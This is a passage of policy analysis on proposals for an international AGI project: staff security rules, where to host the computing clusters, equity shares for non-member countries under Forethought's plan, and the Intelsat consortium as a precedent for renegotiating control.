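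Security rules would exclude some of the staff who could help most. Belfield notes that many government facilities require citizenship and reject people with close relatives in hostile states. MAGIC's scientists couldn't work on similar projects after they left, which would protect secrets but also stop them from taking their skills home.

The country that hosts the machines can seize them, so the choice of site partly determines who controls the project. Belfield would put the main computing clusters in the United States. Forethought would put half the computing power there, and Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral country such as Singapore. The United States has plenty of energy and is unlikely to join a project it can't host, while a small neutral country would find it harder to resist a great power that wanted to take over.

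Under Forethought's plan, South would have no vote unless it invested. The treaty would set aside 10% of the equity for non-members, with half divided equally among countries and half by population. If East and South were the only non-members, South would get 5.6% of the profits, though 57.5% of the people exposed to the risk live there. South could bargain for more by offering sites or threatening to host A's rivals, but its claim would be stronger if it had a vote before the project began.

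Official support for sharing control looks weak. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering spending €100 billion on CERN-inspired AI research over five to seven years. The American commission wanted a project to win a race, and President Trump has rejected "globalist" regulation of AI. A consortium controlled by the United States is still possible, since Intelsat began as one. Its partners accepted American control partly because the first agreement was temporary and guaranteed a renegotiation. Forethought's treaty similarly requires new terms within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. But America's partners in Intelsat expected its lead in satellites to shrink before they renegotiated. If whoever controls AGI only gets stronger, the other members should settle their final share of the votes before the consortium builds AGI.
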